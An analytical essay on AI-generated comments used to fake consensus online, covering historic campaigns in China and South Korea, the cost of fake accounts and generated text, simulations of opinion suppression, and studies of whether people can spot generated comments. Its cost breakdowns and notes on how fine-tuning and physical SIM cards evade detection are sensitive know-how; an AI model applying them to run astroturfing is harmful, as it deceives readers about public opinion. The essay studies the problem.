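# Automatically generated comments that push a sentiment, and their effect on information quality online

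## What comment sections tell readers, and how they have been faked

A generated comment is one written by a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes new text in answer to an instruction. Since about 2020, these programs have been able to write short remarks that pass for those of an ordinary internet user. One person with a model can post hundreds of comments expressing the same attitude to a politician, a product or a planning decision, so that the discussion seems to lean that way. This practice, called sentiment injection, does not require false statements. Whether it makes reliable information harder to find depends first on what people use comments for.

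### What readers take from a comment section

More people read comments than write them. In the Engaging News Project's *Survey of Commenters and Comment Readers*, which questioned a representative sample of Americans in late 2015, 77.9% had read online comments at some point. On news stories, 35% read comments without leaving any, and only 14% had commented. Rajadesingan (2026) points out in *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* that even among commenters, a small set of prolific users writes most of the comments. The opinions in a comment thread are therefore not a representative sample of what readers think.

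Comments have moved closer to the news. Social media and video networks are now the most widely used way of getting news, according to the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* (2026). Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media* (2026) puts the figures at 54%, against 51% for news organisations' own sites and apps. On those platforms, replies usually appear right beside the news item.

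For *Practicing Information Sensibility* (2023), researchers interviewed 35 Americans aged 13 to 24 and had them keep a diary for a week of how they handled information. Many went to the comments for corrections. One said that "if I go into the comments and something's fake, somebody knows about it". They also looked for people with first-hand experience, and sometimes treated a lack of discussion as evidence. Two teenagers looking into a rumour that the singer Katy Perry had killed a nun found nothing conclusive in the news, turned to TikTok, and decided the story must be false because her fans were not discussing it.

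Comments also give readers a rough sense of what most other people think, known as perceived public opinion. Participants in the study used comments to find out which views were normal around them, and some treated the number of people who agreed as evidence: "If all these people have the same info, it had to come from somewhere." That reasoning is fairly sound when the commenters wrote independently, but it fails when one person wrote all the comments.

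A group of 35 is too small to show how common the habit is. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* (2025) surveyed about 97,000 people and found that 22% of those aged 18 to 34, and 17% of those 35 and over, would look at other users' comments to check a suspect news item. In the younger group, only slightly more (24%) would go to a fact-checking website. These figures are self-reported, and people tend to overstate how carefully they check. In an older survey, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Perceptions of Online Comments* (2014), most respondents did not think comments reliable, truthful or representative of public opinion, though sizeable minorities did. The two findings are compatible, since someone may have a low opinion of comments and still glance at them first.

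### An invented thread

Suppose a local newspaper reports that the council will vote on closing Mill Street to cars on Saturdays. Six residents comment. Three like the plan, two dislike it, and one asks where people with disabled parking permits will park. That evening ten more comments arrive, all negative, including "Who asked for this?", "Poor shopkeepers", "Just leave the street alone" and "Can't wait to see the bill".

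The ten added comments have raised opposition from two comments in six to twelve in sixteen. A reader who skims the thread will probably conclude that the town is against the plan, and may never reach the question about parking permits, the only comment to raise something the article left out. Yet none of the ten contains a factual claim about the street, the shops or the council. The only false thing in the thread is the unstated impression that ten residents wrote them.

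Fact-checkers compare claims with evidence, so they cannot check a comment such as "Poor shopkeepers", which contains no claim. The Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* mentions how hard it is to get a fact-check to the people who saw "a specific identifiably false claim", but that problem arises only when there is a claim to check. To show that one person wrote all ten comments, an investigator would need the site's records of accounts and connections, which readers and journalists do not have.

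Moderators might not help much either. Rajadesingan explains that at the New York Times, software estimates how likely staff would be to reject each comment and gives a reason, such as being inflammatory or insubstantial. Staff then review a sample before deciding what to publish. A rule against insubstantial remarks would stop "Sigh", but not the same ten sentiments padded out to three civil sentences each, which a language model can do very well.

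### Text, posting and concealment

Astroturfing is an organised campaign presented as the spontaneous opinion of ordinary people. The ten comments on Mill Street would be a small example. Astroturfers often use fake accounts, either hiding who runs them or posing as people who do not exist. Flooding means posting so much material that genuine contributions become hard to find. Chand Rajendra-Nicolucci, a research fellow at the Knight First Amendment Institute, says its purpose is to distract, confuse and discredit, so a flood can succeed without convincing anyone.

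People tend to use the word "bot" without separating three questions about a comment: whether a model wrote the text, whether software posted it, and whether someone is concealing who is behind it. A nurse who writes poor English may ask a model to phrase an honest account of a hospital shift and then post it under a real name. That comment is generated, but a person posted it and did not conceal who was behind it. A forum's labelled bot that pins the house rules to every thread is an example of automated posting, which means that software submits the comments or votes, but a human wrote the rules. An employee who praises the firm's product under an invented name is concealing who is behind the comment, and needs no software to do so.

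The distinction matters because most remedies address only one of these questions. Software that checks wording will miss the employee and may flag the nurse, while a limit on how fast an account can post affects neither of them. In the Mill Street thread, concealment repeated ten times misleads the reader, and a model makes that repetition easy.

### Commenters in China, clicks in South Korea

Large-scale organised commenting is older than language models. The best-documented case is China, where the state was rumoured to pay people half a yuan per post, hence the nickname "50c party". King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, tested the rumour against an archive of emails that an anonymous blogger had released from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 468,000 people. They extracted 43,757 posts,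 99.3% of which came from more than 200 government offices. They found no sign of bots or of payment by the post, though the officials who posted did draw a salary.

About 80% of the leaked posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans, expressions of gratitude and tributes to martyrs. Almost none argued with anybody, although journalists and scholars had expected them to argue with the government's critics. The posts also came in bursts. After riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, the district office sent out an alert at 5.30 one afternoon, and by eight that evening it was reporting hundreds of new posts on local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream". King and colleagues infer that the posts were meant to draw attention away from events that might bring crowds onto the streets, but they could not measure whether this worked.

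Chinese internet users looked for the wrong kind of post when they tried to spot members of the 50c party. King and colleagues also sampled posts by people whom others had openly accused of belonging to it. Of those posts, 65% argued a case or taunted foreign countries, and 5% were cheerleading.

The well-known national figure of about 448 million posts a year is an extrapolation from this one district. King and colleagues calculated the number of posts per internet user in Zhanggong, applied that rate to the surrounding province of Jiangxi, and then scaled up to the country. Between the last two steps, their count of Jiangxi's internet users drops from about 20 million to 14.68 million, which raises the rate. Using the same count throughout would give a total nearer 330 million. Their estimate that the government fabricates 1 in 178 posts on commercial sites is also too high, because it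 counts all 448 million posts as if they appeared on those sites, although they estimate that more than half were on government sites. The corrected share is nearer 1 in 380. These corrections don't change the order of magnitude, and a national average is a poor guide to any single discussion, since posts that arrive together within a few hours can fill one.

A South Korean blogger named Kim Dong-won, known as "Druking", led a group that supported Moon Jae-in in the presidential election of May 2017. Cho's *The Druking Comment Manipulation Case... Investigation Triggered by Inter-Korean Unified Team Issue* explains that the group used a macro, a program that repeats inputs automatically, called "King Crab". People chose the targets, and the macro pressed "like" and "dislike" on comments beneath news articles on the portals Naver and Daum. Asia Economy's *'Druking Comment Manipulation' Kim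 Kyung-soo... Supreme Court Verdict on the 21st* reports about 88.4 million clicks on some 1,188,000 comments between December 2016 and April 2018, or roughly 74 clicks per comment. The Korea Times (2019) gave a higher total, over 99.7 million. According to Dawn's *South Korean president's ally jailed for 2 years*, the group aimed to rig Naver's algorithms so that stories favourable to Moon became more prominent.

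The investigation began after suspicious comments appeared about plans for a joint North and South Korean women's ice hockey team at the 2018 Winter Olympics. It came to include Kim Kyoung-soo, a close aide of Moon's who had become a provincial governor. The trial court found that he had received regular briefings and had sent the group links to more articles to target. He denied knowing about the software, but the Supreme Court upheld a two-year prison sentence in July 2021, as Kim Rahn (2021) reported in *Guilty verdict on Moon's aide deals blow to administration's legitimacy*. Moon had won by a landslide after a corruption scandal removed the previous president, so the election result is poor evidence of what the clicks achieved. The case does show that a campaign can manipulate a comment section without changing the text of the comments, since Druking's group faked approval clicks to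 change the order in which readers saw them.

### Early statements of the worry

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI opened to selected users in 2020, led several writers to ask what would happen when software could write comments as well as press the buttons. In *Commentdämmerung*, Simon Sarris (2020) imagined someone who wants to stonewall a topic. Whenever the topic comes up, bots fill the thread with the usual arguments among themselves, until a reader looking for a new angle faces 99,000 comments, 99% of them fake. Sarris called the effect "synthetic social pressure" and noted that it depends on words being free to produce. Sarris thought GPT-3 was not yet good enough for this, because people had hand-picked the impressive samples in circulation, but that reservation no longer applies to the models of 2026.

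While GPT-3 was still in private testing, Rajendra-Nicolucci, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, doubted that the quality of its writing was much of an obstacle to using it for misinformation. Critics had said the model wrote like a first-year student. Rajendra-Nicolucci replied that most misinformation is worse than that, and that a tweet or a Facebook post only has to avoid raising alarm.

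*Autoregressive Propaganda*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attack that requires even less. Someone whose opponents rely on an online community can disrupt it without persuading its members, by posting random rubbish that looks human. The rubbish overwhelms the community if the site leaves it up, and trying to remove it starts an arms race that the post predicts moderators will lose. GPT-3 wrote the second half of the post, and one reader described nodding along for a while before deciding that the text "had no side". Another objected that people were using such models as writing assistants, so the change was one of degree and gave little cause for worry. What Zhanggong's offices managed by hand lends this objection some support, but a change of degree can still matter a good deal when staff size was the main limit.

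*'Grassroots' Bot Campaigns Are Coming*, a May 2021 essay by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the security specialist Bruce Schneier on the site Schneier on Security, extends the argument to government. It starts from the millions of fake comments on net neutrality that contractors for telecommunications companies sent to a US regulator in 2017. Those comments were crude, and many were identical, which helped give them away. A language model would word each one differently. Farrell and Schneier worried most that public comments would lose all credibility, which would favour lobbyists who can prove who they are.

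That is a different harm from the one Sarris had in mind, and it limits the other, because fake comments cannot sway a reader who has stopped believing comments. But general scepticism would have a serious drawback as a defence, since that reader also loses the corrections and first-hand reports.

The worry as a whole has four links:

1. Generated comments are cheap to produce and to post.
2. They are hard to filter, for people and for software, without throwing out genuine comments as well.
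3. They change what readers believe, either about the subject itself or about what most other people think of it.
4. They spoil the sources people search. Forums and comment threads belong to the open web, the pages that anyone can read and search engines can index, so an injected sentiment can pass from a thread into search results and into the answers that AI systems build from them.

Generated comments can reach readers in large numbers only if they are both cheap to produce and hard to filter. They can then mislead the people who read them, including people who never search for anything. Separately, they can make search results less reliable, even if they persuaded no one who read the thread.

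## What theory predicts when comments become nearly free

### Spam and effort

Whether people inject comments depends on how much work they take and how many survive moderation. Kyle Kingsbury, who has moderated online communities since about 2004, thinks of spam as having several equilibria, stable arrangements that neither spammers nor moderators have much reason to leave. Spammers do the work because each message has a small chance of earning money or serving a political or emotional purpose. Identical Viagra advertisements are easy to send in bulk and easy to catch. An email that names the target's colleagues and links to a copy of the bank's login page gets past filters more often, but it takes so long to prepare that spammers reserve it for valuable targets.

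A message is worth sending when its chance of working, multiplied by the value of success, exceeds its cost. Suppose a tailored message takes $5 of somebody's time and works once in a hundred tries. It is then worth sending only if success is worth more than $500. If a language model cuts the cost to ten cents and the message still works as often, that threshold falls to $10, and it becomes worthwhile to target a small forum or a local dispute over parking.

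Kingsbury suspects that something like this has already happened to blogs. Over about a year, a new sort of comment appeared on Kingsbury's own site, which made a specific, plausible remark about the post or photograph above it and included a link. One described an hour in the back garden trying to photograph a red flower, then recommended a snow-themed video game. Kingsbury thinks that before 2023 a spammer would probably have paid a person a few cents to write and post that. The only evidence that a model wrote these comments is their style. Either way, moderators have more to read, and each message takes longer to judge when it might come from a clumsy, honest stranger.

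### What fifty comments cost

Companies charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Anthropic's product page *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists prices for a small current model of $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. Writing fifty comments of 30 tokens each would therefore take 1,500 tokens and cost $0.00075. Having the model read a 1,000-token article again for each comment would add half a cent to the total for all fifty. At that rate, a million on-topic comments would cost about $115.

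Fake accounts cost far more than the text they post. Most platforms make new users enter a code sent by text message, and vendors with banks of SIM cards sell this verification to anyone who wants a fake account. A Cambridge team led by Jon Roozenbeek and Anton Dek built an index of its daily price, which *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes as covering 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The account prices below are averages for the year to July 2025, from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

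| What the attacker buys | Price of one | Price of fifty |
|---|---|---|
| Text of a 30-token comment | $0.000015 | $0.00075 |
| Verification on X or Instagram, all countries | $0.10 | $5 |
| Verification on WhatsApp, all countries | $1.02 | $51 |
| Verification in the UK, all platforms | $0.10 | $5 |
| Verification in the US, all platforms | $0.26 | $13 |
| Verification in Australia, all platforms | $3.24 | $162 |
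| Verification in Japan, all platforms | $4.93 | $246.50 |

Fifty accounts on X therefore cost more than 6,000 times as much as the words they post. Even so, Roozenbeek calls the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). When the team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one big vendor and over 90% with another, largely because platforms have learned to block virtual phone numbers, while a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's. At 21%, an attacker who pays for every attempt must buy about 240 verifications to get fifty accounts.

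An account can post more than once, so its cost per comment depends on how long it lasts. Suppose an account costs ten cents and a human writer charges three cents a comment. If moderators close the account after one comment, replacing the writer with a model cuts the total from 13 cents to 10, a saving of 23%. If the account lasts for a hundred comments, the cost per comment drops from 3.1 cents to about 0.1, a saving of 97%. Free text is therefore worth little to an attacker unless the accounts last. Using a model probably also helps them last, since it can vary its wording, and repeated wording is one of the things that exposes a campaign.

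Fake comments were already cheap. According to the University of Cambridge, a 2022 study that Dek co-wrote found that 200 fake comments on a typical social media post cost about ten euros, or five cents each. The main change is that the money can now buy fifty different remarks about the specific article being commented on.

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, modelled the costs of a propagandist who produces content at scale. A language model saves money even if only about a quarter of its output is usable, and a highly reliable one cuts the cost of content, but not of accounts, by up to 70%. Musser also found that when companies monitor how customers use their models to deter propagandists, they add little to the cost for a propagandist who can switch to an open-source model.

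### Counting a thread that contains fakes

Suppose a thread has 100 genuine comments, and 60 of them favour a proposal. If an attacker adds 50 hostile comments, the favourable share falls from 60% to 40% (60 of 150). Just 21 hostile comments would turn the majority into a minority, and at ten cents an account they would cost $2.10. In a thread with 10,000 genuine comments and the same split, the attacker would need 2,001, or about $200 of accounts, so small local discussions are the cheapest to overturn.

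That reader has been fooled, but a better-informed reader might know what share of the comments are fake without knowing which ones, or which way they lean. Suppose that out of 100 comments, 50 are favourable and 30 are fake. If all 30 fakes are favourable, 20 of the 70 genuine comments are favourable (29%), and if all 30 are hostile, 50 of the 70 are (71%). In general, if a share f of the comments is favourable and a share q is fake, support among the genuine commenters lies between (f − q)/(1 − q) and f/(1 − q), with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 as 1.

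Suppose a share f of all comments are in favour and a share q are fake. As long as the fakes are fewer than the comments on either side, the possible range for the share of genuine commenters in favour is q/(1 − q) wide. That is 11 percentage points when a tenth of the comments are fake, 25 when a fifth are, and 43 when 30% are. When f and q are both 50%, the range runs from 0 to 100%, so the reader can't infer anything from the count. The reader can learn more from a lopsided thread, but can be sure that most genuine commenters are in favour only if f exceeds (1 + q)/2, which is 65% when 30% of the comments are fake.

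The formula gives a range of 10% to 60% for the attacked thread, which is 40% favourable and one-third fake. The true figure is 60% because every fake was hostile, but the reader can't know that. A reader who is confident that a single campaign posted all the fakes, and that they all lean the same way, can rule out everything between 10% and 60%. That is hardly more useful, because the reader still can't tell which of the two figures is right.

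The range depends on how many fake comments readers have to allow for, even if there are none. Suppose a site has no fake comments, but its readers have good reason to think that up to 30% might be fake. If a thread splits evenly, they can conclude only that real support is somewhere between 29% and 71%, so they lose information even though nobody has deceived them.

All this treats comments as votes, but some comments are useful in other ways. The question about parking permits in the Mill Street thread is just as useful whoever asked it, while the value of a first-hand report depends on the writer having been there. Injected comments also make useful ones harder to find. Someone who reads ten comments at random out of 100 has a 10% chance of seeing any particular one. Adding 50 injected comments reduces that chance to 6.7%, and adding 900, which takes about $90 worth of accounts, reduces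 it to 1%.

### Simulations of people falling silent

The arithmetic holds the number of genuine comments fixed, but a majority made up of automated comments might also discourage people from commenting. In the 1970s the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a theory called the spiral of silence, in which people who sense disagreement around them keep quiet for fear of isolation. Their silence makes their view look rarer than it is, which silences more of the people who hold it. A minority view can end up dominant this way.

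*Are social bots a real threat?* (Ross, Pilz and colleagues, 2019) turned the theory into a simulation and added bots. *The influence of community structure on opinion expression* (Cabrera, Ross and colleagues, 2021) reused its rules and set them out in detail. Each simulated person, or agent, is randomly given one of two opinions, with equal odds, and never changes it. Each also has a fixed willingness to self-censor, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and a confidence level that changes. At every step, an agent takes the neighbours who are speaking, subtracts the number of opponents from the number of supporters, divides by the total, and adds the result to its confidence. Three supporters and one opponent, for example, add 0.5. The agent speaks if its confidence, rescaled to between 0 and 1, exceeds its willingness to self-censor. Silent neighbours are not counted, so one agent going quiet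 can set off a cascade.

Without bots, these rules tend to produce an apparent consensus, and the best-connected agent's opinion wins 60–70% of the time. In a highly polarised setting, bots making up 2–4% of the network could be enough to tip the outcome in two out of three cases, depending on their position and the network's density.

That result is less dramatic than it sounds, because with opinions split evenly, each side would win about half the runs without bots. If "tip" means that the bots' side came out on top, the bots raised its chances from one half to two thirds. The small share of bots is also less surprising in a population so evenly balanced. When 1,000 agents get their opinions by coin toss, one side leads by about 25 on average, and 2–4% of 1,000 is a similar number, 20 to 40 bots. Cabrera and colleagues found the model more sensitive to the initial split of opinion than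 to anything else they varied. Once a minority fell below roughly 30%, it went almost completely silent even without bots.

Cabrera and colleagues found that minority opinions could survive in a network broken into many small, loosely connected communities, while denser connections made it more likely that one side would go silent everywhere. A comment thread is close to the dense extreme, since everybody who opens it can see the same comments. By the rule above, four bots added to a thread of 50 supporters and 50 opponents lower the confidence of everyone on the other side by a small amount, about 0.04, at every step.

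*The Sound of Silence in Social Networks* (2024) reports simulations with up to 2.1 million agents. In one version, a vocal minority comes to dominate the discussion. In another, agents privately converge on the same view but their public positions still differ, because old statements remain visible after the agents who made them have changed their minds. Injected comments similarly stay visible in a thread until somebody removes them.

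A rival simulation, in *The strength of weak bots* (Keijzer and Mäs, 2021), implies nearly the opposite strategy for an attacker. Its agents can change their beliefs. Each holds several and is more likely to adopt one from a neighbour it already resembles. A bot that posts constantly to many contacts pulls them so far towards its own views that they no longer resemble their friends, who then stop being influenced by them. A less active bot with fewer contacts changes their views slowly enough that they can still pass its message on to their friends. Keijzer and Mäs conclude that the number of bots and messages may matter less than people assume.

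The two results are compatible because one simulation models what people are willing to say and the other models what they believe. Fifty hostile comments might silence supporters without converting any of them. The quiet-bot effect also depends on messages passing from friend to friend, as they do on a social network, and most people don't read the comments under a news story that way.

In *Information Pollution by Social Bots*, Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019) modeled agents who prefer good information but have limited attention. In the model, reaching a critical fraction of the network did more to lower the overall quality of what circulated than making the bots' posts attention-grabbing. This fits the cost calculation fairly well, since an attacker needs accounts and reach more than well-written posts. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly real readers respond.

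### When falsehood is cheaper than truth

These simulations take the number of bots as given. *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, by the economists Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), models how much false content people would choose to produce as it gets cheaper. Producers publish truthful and untruthful items and earn money from visits, with a political motive counted as its equivalent in money. A share ω of consumers can tell truth from lies perfectly and at no cost. The rest can't tell at all and spread their attention over everything. An untruthful item costs a fraction θ of what a truthful one costs.

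A truthful item attracts both groups, while a lie attracts only the people who can't spot it but is cheaper to make. If both groups value new information equally, nobody produces lies as long as ω + θ is greater than 1. Below that line, the share of lies in new content settles at

P = 1 − [ω/(1 − ω) × θ/(1 − θ)]^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ, a number between 0 and 1, describes how quickly extra content stops attracting extra attention. The share settles because lies crowd out truthful items, and the discerning readers then divide their attention among fewer of them, which makes each one more profitable.

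Suppose 60% of consumers can spot lies and σ is 0.5, the value Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet use in their illustrations. Their model then predicts no lies as long as a lie costs at least 40% as much as the truth. Lies make up 59% of new content when they cost 30% as much, 86% at 20%, and 97% at 10%. Li (2025), in *Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms..."*, describes this as potential tipping rather than a smooth response. Li adds that nobody has calibrated the model, which leaves readers "unsure how large the effects might be".

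Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet are confident that AI lowers θ. They are less sure about ω, because AI helps producers disguise lies but could also help consumers detect them. They call this contest the "drone war effect" and presume that producers are ahead, partly because people don't check everything they read. For comments, much depends on how well detectors work on text that is only a sentence or two long.

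Comment threads fit this model only loosely. The only lie in the Mill Street comments was about who wrote them. If no reader can see through it, ω is zero, and the formula gives a fake share of 100% among new comments, however small the cost advantage. Most threads clearly aren't like that. Honest commenters mostly aren't competing for visits, so a flood of fakes doesn't drive them out as it might drive a newspaper out of business. Moderators also remove some comments. And the model leaves out producers' reputations, which Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet say might turn out to be important. The direction of the effect does carry over to comments. Cheaper fakes and less discerning readers each raise the fake share, and the two together raise it faster.

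In the model, information can also get worse without anyone lying. AI systems that summarise other people's reporting take away the visits that fund it, so less reporting gets done. Stiglitz told Fortune (2026) that this extends a paradox from his 1980 paper with Sanford Grossman. If prices reflected all available information, nobody would have a reason to pay to gather it. Chan (2026), in *AI and the Collapse of the www*, reaches a similar result even when all content is truthful and all users are rational. If either is right, the open web could lose reliable pages while unreliable comments multiply.

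Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, tested ideas from this model on two investing sites. They used a detector to estimate which posts from June 2022 to December 2024 were written by a language model. On Seeking Alpha, editors review every article before publication and authors have to disclose their holdings. Generated articles there preceded a 10% fall in disagreement among the comments, and the articles' sentiment helped to predict share prices over the following week. On WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum with no review before publication, the sentiment of generated posts strongly predicted the sentiment of the comments that followed. This pattern did not appear on Seeking Alpha.

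So AI-generated text was associated with better information on one site and with the spread of moods on the other. These are only correlations, though, and the sites' users differ as much as their rules do. Use of AI on WallStreetBets was also 44–55% higher after heavy buying by small investors, so excitement about a share may have produced both the posts and the comments.

### Alexander's sceptical case

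Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts that chatbot propaganda will have much effect. He argues that people already have access to more arguments against Covid vaccines than they will ever read, and that media coverage and their own habits limit their exposure. A million machines repeating those arguments would therefore change very little, and even tailoring them to different audiences would soon bring diminishing returns. This reasoning is persuasive about the spread of arguments but much weaker about the number of comments on each side. In the example thread, the fiftieth hostile comment adds no new argument, yet it still lowers the favourable share by nearly half as much as the first did.

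Alexander worries more about chatbots that approach people individually, or that pose as friends for months and occasionally slip in a message. Alexander's main answer is that people rely on sources they know. Alexander, a well-known blogger, already ignores nearly all of the many strangers who feign friendship, and engages only with people who come with some kind of social proof. Less famous people have sorted themselves into village-like communities whose jargon and standards an off-the-shelf chatbot would struggle to match.

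The bounds support this up to a point. A reader who recognises 20 of the names in the attacked thread and counts only those has a small sample of genuine opinions, with a typical error of about 11 percentage points, but that is better than a range of 10% to 60%. However, the people a reader knows tend to resemble the reader, and many people open the comments to find a stranger who was there.

Small communities may not be safe either. In *The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess*, Kingsbury describes plausible, apparently model-written applications to join a small server on the social network Mastodon. The server had little reach and active moderators, which should have made it a poor target. Kingsbury spotted the applications but, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, reports having neither the time nor the emotional energy to keep screening them, knowing that a wrong decision "costs a real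 human being their connection to a niche community".

Alexander also expects defences to improve. If puzzles that distinguish people from machines stop working, sites could ask for proof of humanity, rely on long-standing Google or Facebook accounts, or charge a fee. Sites would have strong reasons to act before users gave up on them, and Alexander worries more about the loss of privacy than about the bots. Account prices support the argument that higher costs deter manipulation. At Japan's price of $4.93 per account, the 21 comments that overturn the example thread would cost about $104 instead of $2.10, which would stop a prankster but probably not a property developer. High prices in one country protect only platforms that tie an account to its place of registration. As Roozenbeek notes, a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about American elections and most users will never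 notice.

Alexander next argues that companies would risk a backlash, because anyone who discovered that a friend of a year was a Pepsi chatbot would never buy another Pepsi. That risk deters companies only if people can trace the bot to them, and short comments in a thread give little evidence of who is behind them. In Alexander's other example, however, suspicion has spread beyond the people recruited. Israel has recruited volunteers to support it in comment sections, and Alexander notes that anyone who defends Israel online now faces accusations of being one of them. Some of the accused are sincere, and readers who believe the accusations are assuming a higher q.

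Alexander thinks established institutions would win a race to deploy bots because they have more people and more support from technology companies, so the more likely danger is that these institutions drown out dissent. China's fabricated posts fit that prediction well. Alexander also thinks most bots will promote cryptocurrency scams, since people rarely change their minds about big political questions and Ponzi schemes make more money. Kingsbury's spam, which advertised video games and market reports, supports this. Such bots waste readers' attention but don't change how many comments appear to favor each side of a public question.

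Alexander's last argument is that bots are either worse to talk to than people, and so easy to ignore, or just as good, and so beneficial in their own right. This argument also fails when readers count comments to judge how many people hold a view. If one person posts a good argument under fifty names, readers gain one argument but count 49 supporters who don't exist.

Alexander's forecasts for 2030 include a 95% chance that fewer than a tenth of the blog's readers will report having had a friend for more than a month who was, or probably was, secretly a chatbot. They also include an 85% chance that readers' median estimate of the share of chatbots among the Twitter accounts they follow will be 5% or less, and a 90% chance that humans will still write most of the top ten politics blogs on the publishing platform Substack. These forecasts cover friends, followed accounts and established writers,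 so all of them could come true even if comments from strangers became useless as evidence of what people think.

Alexander comes close to conceding this. If chatbots get good, Alexander expects to block more strangers who get in touch and to be more reluctant to debate unknown people in comment sections, though the effect might not be strong. Alexander nearly blocked one woman as spam, but she turned out to be a reader of the blog, and they had a good conversation.

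## Tests of whether people recognise generated comments

If readers could recognise generated comments, they could ignore them, and the comments would do little harm. Since 2019, when language models were far weaker than they are now, researchers have tested whether people can recognise such comments.

### A Medicaid consultation in Idaho

In October 2019, Idaho was asking the US government to approve work-reporting rules for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Max Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes a program that sent 1,001 generated comments to the federal consultation over four days. They made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments it received. Weiss withdrew them as soon as the consultation closed.

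Weiss generated the text with the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Weiss trained it further on 18,896 comments from earlier consultations in other states, after changing the place names and governors in them to Idaho's. The model produced 179,034 comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept roughly the better half, which any real campaign could also do.

Weiss then recruited readers online and screened them with six easy comments, three of which were obviously incoherent or off topic. Only 108 of the 198 people got at least five right. Each of those 108 judged 20 more comments, drawn from 50 generated ones and 50 that other people had submitted, and could double their pay by scoring well. They were right 49.63% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

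Readers called 31% of the generated comments bots, and 33% of the human ones, so their suspicions did not help them tell the two apart. Typos, capital letters and stray brackets seem to have made readers more likely to mistake human comments for generated ones. Fewer than half of the readers thought a human had written the human comment "Please NO restrictions." No reader doubted a generated comment in which an invented physician worried about the poor.

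Consultation comments are probably easy to imitate. Many people adapt wording from campaign groups, and a few in Idaho apparently left in the placeholder "[Insert Comment Here]". A person using stock phrases sounds much like a model trained on them. Forum threads should be harder to imitate because people there joke and answer each other.

### Forum threads and tweets

Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, showed 203 people pairs of Reddit conversations about the same post, one real and one generated, and asked which was human. They chose correctly 61% of the time. The figure was 66% when the generated conversation came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and 56% when it came from Llama 3 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download. The prompt simply asked the models to behave like Reddit users. In an earlier test of GPT-3, people chose correctly 59% of the time, but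 paid crowdworkers had written the human conversations.

Choosing between two threads is easier than judging one alone, because the reader always has a genuine example for comparison. Under the standard statistical model of such choices, 61% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 58% on single threads. Readers did best on threads of eight comments and fell back towards chance on threads of sixteen, perhaps because their attention wandered.

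Bouleimen and colleagues looked at how the 58 best readers explained their choices. Nearly half mentioned tone, mainly a lack of sarcasm, irony or humour. Others found the generated threads too formal, too agreeable or too full of explanations. Chat assistants tend to write this way, but an attacker can train a model to avoid many of these traits.

In *When Detection Fails* (2025), Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko of the National Research Council of Canada gave several existing models extra training, called fine-tuning, on up to 2,000 tweets about random topics. This took between ten minutes and three hours per model and cost between three cents and $26. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o used far more emojis than people did. When one of its tweets was compared with a human tweet, both picked at random, the chance that GPT-4o's had more emojis was 92 percentage points higher than the chance that the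 human's had more. Fine-tuning cut that gap to 5 points, and the equivalent gap in length from 60 points to 8.

Dawkins and colleagues ran a study with 250 people, using tweets on contested topics such as abortion and Brexit. When a fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote the generated tweets, readers were right 54% of the time.

An accuracy of 54% is nearly useless in practice. Suppose 30% of the comments in a thread are generated, and a reader judges each kind correctly 54% of the time. A comment the reader thinks is generated then has a 33% chance of being so, barely above the 30% for any comment in the thread. If the reader ignores every suspicious comment, they also ignore 46% of the genuine ones, and the generated share of what remains falls only to 27%.

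GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports a more recent test, though on news texts rather than comments. In 2,318 judgments on text from six models, 1,054 participants could not reliably tell machine from human writing, even when the model was small enough to run on a good home computer. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject did somewhat better. Accuracy also fell after about 30 texts, but the average participant judged only two, so that finding must rest on a few people.

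People recognised GPT-4o's comments more often than Llama 3's, possibly because of GPT-4o's polish as a chatbot, so a newer model isn't necessarily harder to spot. But fine-tuning is so cheap that the latest chatbot's default style is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could post.

### Readers who are not looking for machines

Everyone in these tests knew that a machine had written some of the texts. People reading comments online get no such warning and probably never ask whether a machine wrote them. However, they can see details that were hidden in the tests, such as the commenter's name, posting history and timing, which could expose a clumsy campaign. Laboratory accuracy could therefore overestimate or underestimate accuracy in ordinary reading, though I expect it to be an overestimate for casual readers.

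Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, ran a field experiment in 2020, which they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and GPT-3 wrote new ones modelled on them. Kreps and Kriner then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 US state legislators, who did not know that a machine had written some of them, and compared how often the student-written and machine-written emails got replies.

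The reply rate for the generated letters was only about two percentage points lower overall. Reply rates were practically identical on gun control and health care. The generated letters did slightly better on education, though the difference could easily be due to chance. They did worse on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, but by no more than about four points.

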